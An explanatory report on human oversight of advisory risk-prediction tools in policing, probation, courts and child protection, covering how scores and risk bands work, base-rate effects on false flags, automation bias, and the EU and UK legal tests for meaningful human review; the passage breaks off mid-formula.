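# Human oversight of advisory risk-prediction tools when staff and time are short

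## What is an advisory risk tool, and who is meant to decide?

Police forces, probation services, courts and child-protection agencies use risk-prediction tools to estimate how likely a person is to commit an offence, suffer harm or cause it. An advisory tool gives this estimate but leaves the decision to an officer (a police or probation officer, a caseworker or a member of prison staff) or, in court, a judge. The decision may be whether to hold someone in custody before trial, how closely to supervise a person after release, or which families to visit first.

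American courts and prisons have assessed risk since at least the 1930s, according to *Risk Assessment*, a guide from the criminal-justice news site The Appeal. For decades they relied on the personal judgement of a psychologist, social worker or probation officer. Statistical tools have since spread widely. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than 200 tools are available to criminal-justice agencies around the world.

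An advisory tool's output takes effect only if someone acts on it, whereas an automated decision takes effect without anyone having to agree. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of British criminal-justice tools, describes a typical advisory tool. A digital service suggests a security category for a new prisoner, and staff review the suggestion and can change it. In practice, the distinction depends on the staff, since an officer who confirms every suggestion without looking has in effect left the decision to the tool.

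### One case from record to decision

HMPPS, the prison and probation service of England and Wales, has used statistical predictors since the early 1990s. Its *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020), whose current version dates from March 2026, covers every step in the process.

Suppose a man is starting a community sentence. His age, sex and criminal history go into the system first. These are static factors, which nobody can alter during the sentence. A probation officer then answers questions about things that can change, such as his housing, work, drinking, drug use, temper and attitudes. HMPPS notes that the score can vary with how the officer answers, so the officer influences the result before there is a score to oversee.

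The model gives each factor a weight. Analysts set the weights by studying large samples of people whose later records they already had and finding which factors were more common among those who reoffended. The model adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a percentage, the risk score. On the Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor, or CSRP, the score is the estimated chance that the man will commit a seriously harmful offence within two years and receive a formal sanction for it. The predicted outcome therefore excludes offences that nobody reported or proved, which are also missing from the history that goes into the model.

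Some tools can be scored by hand. American courts use the Public Safety Assessment before trial, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points used to score the risk that a defendant will miss court. A pending charge adds one point and a prior conviction adds another. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, more than one adds four, and an older missed hearing adds one. A defendant with a pending charge and a single recent missed hearing has three points, which convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. A locally written table then links the scores to suggested conditions of release.

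Next the score becomes a risk band. The probation guidance gives these cut-offs for the CSRP and for a second predictor, which covers violent reoffending of every degree, most of it less serious:

| Band | Serious reoffending within two years (CSRP) | Any violent reoffending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–0.99% | 0–29% |
| Medium | 1–2.99% | 30–59% |
| High | 3–6.89% | 60–79% |
| Very high | 6.9% and above | 80–99% |

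"High" thus begins at 3% on one predictor and at 60% on the other. Neither cut-off is a mistake, because serious violence is rare. The average CSRP score on the community caseload was about 1.6% in June 2023, and someone at 3% is well above most people on supervision. But the model predicts that at least 93 of every 100 people in the high CSRP band will go two years without a sanction for a serious offence, and an officer who sees only the word "high" cannot know that. The Appeal describes a similar problem in the American federal courts, where a pretrial tool sorts defendants into five levels. Fewer than 20% of the people at level 5 are charged with a new offence while on release, but a judge might take that level to mean a risk of 80 to 100%.

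Cut-offs also give different labels to people with nearly the same risk, such as those scoring 29 and 30 when medium starts at 30. For this reason, Kent and colleagues call thresholds essentially arbitrary. They would rather give officers the probability itself, though they concede that it is harder to interpret without training and that officers may invent their own cut-offs.

The officer then reads the score alongside the file. Probation officers in England and Wales take the score as a starting point, weigh the risks and strengths in the person's life, consider how soon harm could happen, and assign a level of "risk of serious harm". This level determines how much supervision and control the person gets. The four levels have the same names as the four bands, but the officer judges the level separately, so it can differ from the band.

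HMPPS illustrates this with a prisoner it calls Mr X, who has some history of violence and a CSRP score in the medium band. Since his sentence began, he has been in frequent fights, and staff have found a makeshift weapon hidden in his cell. The prison dealt with the weapon through its own disciplinary process, so there was no conviction and the score does not include it. His officer writes down which of his problems the score already reflects, such as impulsiveness and poor temper control, and which it leaves out, namely the weapon and disputes over drug dealing. The officer concludes that serious offending could happen at any time, which is the definition of high risk. An override is a decision or rating that differs from the tool's, whether upward or downward.

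### Statistical tools and structured checklists

The CSRP is a statistical tool, or "actuarial" in the older term. It applies fixed rules, so the same inputs produce the same score no matter who enters them. Some statistical tools use a simple weighted sum. Others use machine learning to find more complicated patterns in past cases, which can make it very hard to tell how much any one factor affected the score.

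A second family of tools structures professional judgement instead of calculating a prediction. These tools list the factors an officer must consider and leave the weighing to the officer. Police in England and Wales assess registered sex offenders with one such framework, the Active Risk Management System. The officer considers six risk factors, five protective factors and a statistical score, then assigns a high, medium or low priority. Kent and colleagues point out that two officers can follow the framework correctly and rate the same man differently. That also makes errors harder to trace, because a wrong rating may come from the framework or from the person who applied it.

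Many systems combine structured professional judgement with statistical prediction. Probation officers in England and Wales fill in the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a long questionnaire that includes statistical predictors. The Prison Reform Trust, a charity, classes OASys as a tool for structuring professional judgement, while *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structured actuarial framework. HMPPS planned to replace OASys during 2026 with Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths, which also draws on statistical reoffending data.

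A designer's intentions are a poor guide to a tool's effect. British police use a checklist called DASH in domestic abuse cases. Its author meant it to structure a conversation between officer and victim, but the resulting risk grade determines who gets specialist help, and victims graded standard or medium typically receive little or none. Kent and colleagues conclude that DASH functions as a predictive tool, whatever its original purpose, and that agencies should scrutinise it as one.

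### Why agencies want a score and keep an official

Officials' decisions vary widely. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* cites a study of one American jurisdiction in which some judges released roughly half of defendants before trial and others almost 90%. The researchers then simulated the use of a checklist with two items, the defendant's age and the number of earlier missed hearings. They estimated that if the judges had followed it, they would have detained 30% fewer people with no corresponding rise in misconduct, and their decisions would have been more consistent with one another. In practice, judges are free to ignore such a checklist.

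*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that compared tools directly with unaided judgement, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgements of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than people did without a tool. The advantage remained after adjustment for risk of bias in the studies and held across populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

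That is good evidence for using a tool but weaker evidence for using one to advise a person, because the comparison was between a score and a person without one, whereas an advisory tool gives the score to a person who then decides. Being better than unaided judgement is also a modest standard. Burghart's *Risk assessment at the policing stage* summarises a meta-analysis of 29 studies of police tools, covering 256,125 people. The pooled AUC was 0.67, which means the tools had about a 67% chance of ranking a random person who went on to have the outcome above a random person who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Studies led by a tool's own developers reported notably better results than independent ones.

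Agencies also want a risk score to help them rank their caseload and decide whom to watch most closely. Fewer than 0.5% of the people HMPPS supervises go on to commit an offence serious enough for a formal review, and no service can watch everyone as closely as it would want to watch those few.

The first reason to keep an official is that they may know facts missing from the data, like the weapon in Mr X's cell. Some of these facts can be added. UK government research on predicting serious violence among people on probation recommends including behaviour in prison among the predictors, so part of Mr X's record would count towards his score. But no database will hold everything an officer hears in an interview. Kent and colleagues give the example of a person who may be hunted by a gang.

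A human decision-maker is also needed so that people are treated as individuals. A score describes what happened, on average, to people who resembled this one on the factors in the model. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected to his sentence on that ground in a 2016 case. The state's supreme court rejected the objection because a human judge had set the sentence and had not relied on the score alone. Someone must also be accountable for the result. HMPPS tells its staff that any decision may face public scrutiny or legal challenge, and that they should record their reasons along with the evidence against their own conclusion.

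Brookings says a judge must be able to overrule the tool, even though this discretion may make decisions less accurate and less consistent. Kent and colleagues report that the law professor Christopher Slobogin argues against adjusting the result of a well-validated tool at all, because officials' intuitions mostly rest on factors the tool has already counted. They also cite a study by Guay and Parent in which clinicians' overrides made predictions worse overall, with downward overrides worse than upward ones. HMPPS similarly warns its officers that overriding the score in domestic abuse cases usually makes predictions of reoffending less accurate. Other researchers reply that tools miss too much about individuals to be used alone. Both sides, however, object to counting the same fact twice, and the override for Mr X is defensible because the officer separated the facts already in the score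 from those that were not.

### What a flag is worth

The tool can make two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when it flags someone as high risk but the predicted outcome does not happen. A false negative occurs when it does not flag someone and the outcome does happen. How many of each an officer encounters depends on the tool and, more than most people expect, on the base rate, which is the share of all assessed people to whom the outcome happens.

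In a hypothetical example, an agency assesses 10,000 people, and the outcome will happen to 500 of them (a base rate of 5%). The tool flags 80% of those 500 and correctly clears 80% of the other 9,500.

| | Outcome happens | Outcome does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 7,600 | 7,700 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,300 people flagged, 400 (about 17%) have the outcome. The tool classifies 80% of people in each group correctly, yet about 83% of its flags are false, because the group without the outcome is nineteen times as large and a fifth of it outnumbers the whole of the other group. With a base rate of 1.6%, close to the average CSRP score, only about 6% of the same tool's flags would be correct. This imaginary example is generous, since a flag with these error rates has an AUC of 0.80, well above the 0.67 that police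 tools achieve.

The flag is still informative. The flagged group has more than three times the average risk, while the risk among the 7,700 others falls to about 1.3%. An officer therefore has good reason to open a flagged person's file but little reason to assume that the person is dangerous.

Agencies can change the balance between false positives and missed cases by moving the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the 500 but adds false positives, and a higher one does the reverse. Durham Constabulary's HART tool, for example, was set to produce extra false positives in order to miss fewer dangerous people. Which error is worse depends on what a flag leads to. An unnecessary offer of support does less harm than an unnecessary month in a cell, though Kent and colleagues add that even harmless false positives use up specialist time that others need. Moving the cut-off also can't remove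 every unfairness. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool whose scores mean the same thing in both will, except in special cases, have different false positive and false negative rates for each group.

The officer in the example has two jobs. One is to identify as many as possible of the 1,900 false flags among the 2,300 flagged cases. The other, which is easier to forget, is to notice some of the 100 people the tool missed among the 7,700 it did not flag. An officer can do neither through scepticism alone. Dismissing half the flags at random would leave 200 true ones and 950 false ones, so the share that were true would still be about 17%, and the officer would have dismissed 200 people who went on to have the outcome. The share improves only if the officer knows something relevant that the score leaves out, which requires reading files, making calls and talking to people.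 At an hour per case, reviewing the flagged group alone would take 2,300 hours, more than a full-time officer works in a year. An agency's capacity is the number of cases it can review, or act on, with the staff and services it has.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes two ways in which the person in this role can fail. Automation bias is over-reliance on the tool's advice even when other sources give warning signs; in its wider sense, it includes missing what the tool fails to flag. In the example, an officer with this bias confirms all 2,300 flags and never opens the other files, so all 2,000 of the tool's errors stand. Selective adherence means following the advice when it fits what one already believes about a person or group, and discounting it otherwise. An officer who does this overrides the tool, perhaps often, and would seem careful if judged by the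 number of overrides. But the overrides go to people the officer was already inclined to trust, so the remaining false positives disproportionately affect everyone else.

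## What does the law require of the person who decides?

Legislators, regulators and courts have mostly responded to risk scores by insisting that a person take part in the decision, but how much that person has to do varies widely. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are manuals, policies and court rulings on American risk tools. Green sorts them by the principle each one stresses. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that an official must keep discretion, including the freedom to override the tool. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

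Read literally, a ban on solely automated decisions does not cover the officer who confirms all 2,300 of a tool's flags without opening another file, because a person signed off on every case. A rule protecting discretion does not prohibit this either, because the officer was free to override the tool. Only a test of meaningful involvement gives anyone grounds to object.

Few of these rules bind the officer personally. European and British data-protection duties fall on the "controller", the body that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In these cases the controller is usually the police force, probation service or local authority.

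### When a score counts as the decision

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). An EU directive applied the idea more generally in 1995, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has included it since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's behaviour or reliability, as a risk score does.

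Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. An agency investigating a family can hardly rely on a contract or on consent, so in practice it would need such a law. Police and other criminal-justice bodies come under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive instead, which Green describes as imposing similar restrictions.

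The restriction on decisions based "solely" on automated processing could be easy to avoid if any human involvement were enough to escape it. The EU's data-protection authorities tried to prevent that in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) instead examined what the score does. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

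The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the woman an explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not have the information. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with someone. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

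An organisation can therefore break Article 22 even if a person signs every decision. It is less clear how far this applies to public agencies. A child-protection agency that buys scores from an outside company is in much the same position as the lender. An agency that runs its own tool both produces the score and makes the decision, so the gap that worried the German court does not arise in the same way, although officials may rely on the score just as heavily.

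The ruling also did not set a limit on how much reliance is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the referring court's account of lending practice. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the passage, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Spanish police accept a domestic-violence tool's rating in about 95% of cases, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they rely on the tool as heavily as the lenders did, since an officer who reads every file may still agree with a good tool most of the time. It would be more informative to know what officers do when the file contradicts the score.

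Regulators have begun to enforce Article 22 with large fines. In October 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated, which makes the case simpler than one involving a human reviewer. It leaves open what a regulator would do about a reviewer who approves everything. Uber has appealed.

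### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

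These articles cover bodies such as local authorities doing child-protection work. Police and probation services handling data for law-enforcement purposes follow parallel provisions in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. Under both, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The British statute thus covers the quality of the human contribution, which EU law leaves to guidelines.

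However, failing the test now has milder consequences than before. If nobody was meaningfully involved, a police force may still take the decision, but it must tell the person about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them challenge the decision. If such a decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the force needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision.

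The force can set these safeguards aside in some cases, for instance when telling someone about a decision would prejudice a criminal investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

The British approach therefore depends more on human review after the decision. Twelve of the laws and bills in Green's survey provide for such review. Green had already criticised this arrangement because people have to ask for a review after the decision has harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so.

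The law-enforcement provisions also leave a gap for missed cases, because they cover only decisions that adversely affect the person whose data the force is using. If a tool wrongly rates a violent man as low risk and the police leave him alone, the decision has no adverse effect on him. The person he goes on to hurt has no claim under these provisions unless the force was also making a decision about her. A tool that grades victims is different, because a low grade may deprive a victim of specialist help. But for tools that rate potential offenders, the provisions address false positives and leave it to the agency to look for false negatives.

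The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, has set out how it reads the new test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A human reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
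- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because no human is involved in the unchecked decisions. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision.

According to the ICO, entering data into a system that then makes the decision does not count as meaningful involvement. This matters in probation, where officers' answers to a questionnaire help to produce the score. Answering may take a good deal of judgement, but an officer who then accepted the score without reading it would have a weak claim to have reviewed it. The officer in the case of Mr X would have a strong claim, having recorded what the score left out and why that changed the rating. The ICO also tells organisations to keep a record of how the human took part.

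The ICO's introduction to the guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), limits it to the UK GDPR and refers law-enforcement bodies to a separate guide, although the same statutory phrase applies to them. The guidance is also unfinished. The ICO published a draft for consultation in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November. A statutory code of practice is to follow.

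The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported, and much of the AI involved makes no decisions about people. The assessment adds that many organisations call their systems "decision support", but this label keeps them outside the rules on automated decisions only if the human involvement is real.

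### Discretion in American courts

*State v. Loomis* is the best-known American ruling on a judge's use of a risk score. The score came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Eric Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because the developer treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group rather than him.

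The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. A judge who considers the score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required pre-sentence reports to carry written warnings, including that COMPAS relies on group data and that some studies had raised questions about whether it overstates the risk posed by minority defendants.

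Green reads the Wisconsin case alongside *Malenchik v. State*, a 2010 ruling in which Indiana's supreme court left the weight of risk scores to trial judges' "sound discernment and discretion". Both courts accepted the tools because judges remained free to disagree with them. Wisconsin's court also required judges to give reasons, which an appeal court can check. But the transcript could look the same whether a judge reached the sentence independently or started from the score and then found reasons for it.

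Rijo reports that in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union required organisations making automated decisions to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to the regulator or a court, and cannot simply refuse to explain.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes the overseer's task in more detail. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. An annex lists many of these, including tools that law-enforcement authorities use to assess someone's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim of crime. The annex does not name child-protection screening tools, so their status may depend on how regulators read its entry on public services. The Act's definition of an AI system probably excludes simple checklists that staff score by hand.

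Article 14 binds the provider, usually the company that develops the tool. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. This is a modest demand, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. The article does not mention selective adherence. An officer who overrides the tool only for people he already trusts could still have every ability it lists.

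Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A police force could not meet this requirement by naming a junior officer who has had no training, or one whose superiors forbid overriding the tool.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not apply to tools that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Having a person sign off on the tool's output is therefore not enough to qualify for the exception.

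Tools that predict reoffending are close to the boundary between high-risk and banned uses. The high-risk list covers those that do *not* rest solely on profiling, such as a score that an officer combines with an interview and other evidence. If the officer adds nothing, "solely" is as hard to apply as it is in Article 22 of the GDPR, but here using the tool could be a banned practice.

### What applies in December 2026

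| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | EU public bodies outside criminal law enforcement, and private organisations | In force since May 2018 |
| Law Enforcement Directive | EU police and criminal-justice bodies | In force through national laws |
| UK test of meaningful involvement | British public bodies and private organisations | In force since 5 February 2026; ICO guidance in draft |
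| *State v. Loomis* | Wisconsin judges passing sentence | In force since 2016 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and deployers in the EU | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of the high-risk tools described above | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act's oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, confirms that the delay covers the organisations that use these tools as well as those that supply them. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one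 standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment only postponed them. Public authorities may have even longer for tools already in use, because the 2024 text gave them until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply.

### Whether people can do what the rules assume

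Green's more basic objection is that policymakers assume people can oversee algorithms but rarely cite evidence for it. None of the seven documents that call for meaningful involvement defines it precisely, but he finds three elements in them: the reviewer must be able to disagree with the tool, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the tool's advice. He considers each element either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to achieve. For example, officials in courts and child protection can already override the tools, but he cites research in which they tended to do so badly.

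He also concludes that a rule nobody can fulfil does harm, because it reassures the public about a poor tool and lets the vendor and the agency shift blame to the official who makes the final decision. One of his examples is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a tool to help screen child-welfare calls. The county predicted that the tool would cause few unintended harms, on the grounds that workers were willing to use their own discretion.

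Green's survey is better evidence for his description of the policies than for how common each type is. He found the documents by searching news, academic literature and vendors' material, and ten of the 41 concern American tools he chose because they were controversial. He also wrote before the SCHUFA ruling, the final AI Act and the British reform. The ICO's draft criteria now supply some of the definition he found missing, but they mostly restate his three elements, so they do little to answer the objection that people cannot meet them.

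That charge is about outcomes, and Green's own evidence is mixed, since he cites a study in which Allegheny staff caught many of the tool's errors. Some legal reasons for having a human decider, such as giving a person someone to answer to, require the human to have really considered the case, but not to be more accurate. Green would instead make agencies justify both the tool and the oversight with evidence, and win public approval, before they use the tool.

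### Minutes, staffing and workload

None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a number of reviewers for risk scores. Legislators have set a minimum number of reviewers for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 14 of the AI Act generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police.

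The closest the law comes to a staffing duty is the requirement in Article 26 that overseers have the "necessary support". An overseer who has one afternoon to review 200 files arguably lacks it. But the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources in carrying out oversight, which an underfunded agency could cite in its defence.

The ICO's guidance that every decision must be reviewed offers a more promising basis for challenging rushed reviews. Suppose an officer must decide 60 flagged cases in a seven-hour day, which allows seven minutes for each. If reading a file properly takes 30 minutes, the officer can review only 14 cases and must sign off the other 46 without a proper reading. The guidance does not explicitly rule out seven-minute reviews, but it requires the reviewer to take the relevant data into account, and the agency's own records would show that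 the officer could not have done so in every case. The EU's GDPR adds some pressure because it requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

The consequences of such a finding depend on the country. In the EU, the agency would need a law authorising automated decisions. A British agency could concede that 46 of the decisions were automated and offer the safeguards instead, as long as the tool used no sensitive data. For an agency short of staff, handling the few people who complain may well take less staff time than reading every file.

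Fines are an uncertain deterrent too. Both the GDPR and the AI Act let each EU country decide how far regulators may fine public authorities, so a public agency might not face a penalty like Uber's.

The Data Protection Act lets British ministers make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement in a law-enforcement decision does or does not count as meaningful. They could specify that a review does not count if the officer's caseload exceeds a set limit, or that a brief check is enough.

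## What makes a human review real?

An officer can sign a decision without properly reviewing it. The law requires meaningful involvement but sets no minimum time per case, so agencies have to work out what a genuine review needs. Meaningful human oversight is review by a person who has the information, time, training and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them. Whether officers do use them depends partly on whether they face negative consequences for overriding the tool and whether anyone else can check their work.

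### What the reviewer needs

Real failures rarely have a single cause, but some come close enough to show what each condition contributes.

An officer needs information the score leaves out, like the weapon in Mr X's cell, and also needs to know what produced the score. From 2013 the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to pick out childcare-benefit claims that might be wrong or fraudulent, and a civil servant had to review each person it flagged. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), these reviewers received no information about why a score was high. Applicants who were not Dutch got higher scores. A reviewer who didn't know this could not discount the effect of nationality, and might have taken a high score as a sign of something suspicious elsewhere in the claim. The authorities falsely accused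 tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud.

The effect of time is easier to isolate among patent examiners, although they review inventions rather than people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output, cites research on promotions that reduced the hours an examiner had for each application. A newly promoted examiner knows as much as before and presumably has no less authority. Yet after these promotions, examiners searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity. Approval was the easy answer for them, as accepting the score on the screen is for an officer.

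People who review risk scores need training in what outcome the tool predicts, over what period, and what the data omit. An officer can read a whole file carefully and still go wrong by assuming that "high" on the CSRP means "likely", when the band starts at 3%. Inadequate training also contributed to two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which an automated system kept pushing the aircraft's nose down. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data-protection supervisor, says the pilots hesitated or struggled to overrule the system because it was opaque and they were poorly trained, even though their own lives were at risk. They were also short of time.

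Expert reviewers achieve little if they have no authority over how a tool is used. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a choice that makes no real difference, like a stop button that doesn't work, a "pseudo-option". Reviewers can also have formal authority that is hard to use. Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles by computer in 2014, and HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category.

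Officers can be discouraged from overriding a tool even without a formal penalty. If an agency requires a written justification, countersigned by a manager, for every override but nothing for accepting a score, even an officer with plenty of time, good training and full authority has a reason to agree with the tool. Sterz and colleagues expect people who doubt that they could explain an override to avoid making one if they would have to file a report. The EDPS identifies another deterrent, the fear that the tool will turn out to have been right. Targets can also discourage overrides. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* of productivity goals that reward staff for accepting AI output quickly.

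Finally, without a record, nobody else can tell a careful review from a rubber stamp. If Mr X's officer had written only "high", a manager could not have checked the reasoning and Mr X could not have disputed the claim about drug dealing. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* found a similar problem in the Polish system, where profiling blurred the criteria for getting help, excluded many unemployed people from job programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

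### Where the definitions differ

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide for American agencies, defines meaningful human oversight by six features: access to information, sufficient time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability.

Sterz and colleagues instead start with what the reviewer needs: causal power (the ability to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and the options), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or tedium can undermine) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk).

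Gaube and colleagues break human review into steps. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer must then have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

| Condition | Council on Criminal Justice | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Named | Part of epistemic access | Must be available, noticed and understood |
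| Time | Named | Time pressure weakens epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power | Affects noticing and feasibility |
| Training | Named | Can support all four conditions | Helps with noticing and interpreting |
| Authority | Named | Part of causal power | Part of the capability to act |
| Freedom from penalty | Not in the definition | Affects intentions | Affects willingness and feasibility |
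| Record | Named | Not a condition | In the template for planning oversight |
| Motive | Not in the definition | Named, as fitting intentions | Part of willingness |

The Council's list is practical because an agency can supply, and an auditor can verify, most of the items on it. It also fits the evidence from Poland. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) used several methods to study oversight of the job-centre tool and found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped that oversight. Earlier research had concentrated on the limits of individual cognition.

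But, as with Article 14 of the AI Act, an officer could have everything on the Council's list and still practise selective adherence. Accountability would catch this only if someone compared his overrides across groups. Sterz and colleagues object directly to deliberate selective adherence. Their example is a racist reviewer of university admissions who overwrites the system's output whenever it ranks people of colour highly, and who therefore lacks fitting intentions. An officer who is unaware of his bias is a harder case because he may sincerely want to reduce risk. Gaube and colleagues' condition of correct interpretation addresses his case better, since they recognise that prior beliefs affect how people read the evidence.

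The Council's guide also has a weakness on penalties, because it makes disagreeing with a tool more work than agreeing. Under its baseline requirements, agencies must document every override with the officer's reasons, but officers who agree don't have to give any. For tools that pose a substantial risk, which would include most of those used in custody or supervision decisions, the guide adds protection for whistleblowers and a full audit trail of all use. The trail also records when officers agree, though they still don't have to explain why.

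An officer handling one case at a time can correct a wrong score but is unlikely to see that a tool overrates the risk of a whole group. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube and colleagues therefore call for at least two layers of oversight beyond the individual reviewer: people who monitor patterns across many cases and can have the tool retrained or redesigned, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

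They also judge oversight by its results, considering it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EDPS likewise calls oversight meaningful only if it improves decisions. Judging by results is a much stricter test than the Council's, because a well-trained officer with ample time and authority can still make decisions worse.

### When review reduces errors

Any reviewer who can correct a tool's mistakes can also overrule it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". Whether review helps depends on the balance between these two errors.

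Let *e* be the share of cases the tool gets wrong, *h* the share of those errors the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils. After review, a fraction *e*(1 − *h*) of all cases are errors the reviewer left in place. The tool was right in the other 1 − *e* of cases, and the reviewer has spoiled a fraction *f* of these. The error rate after review is therefore:

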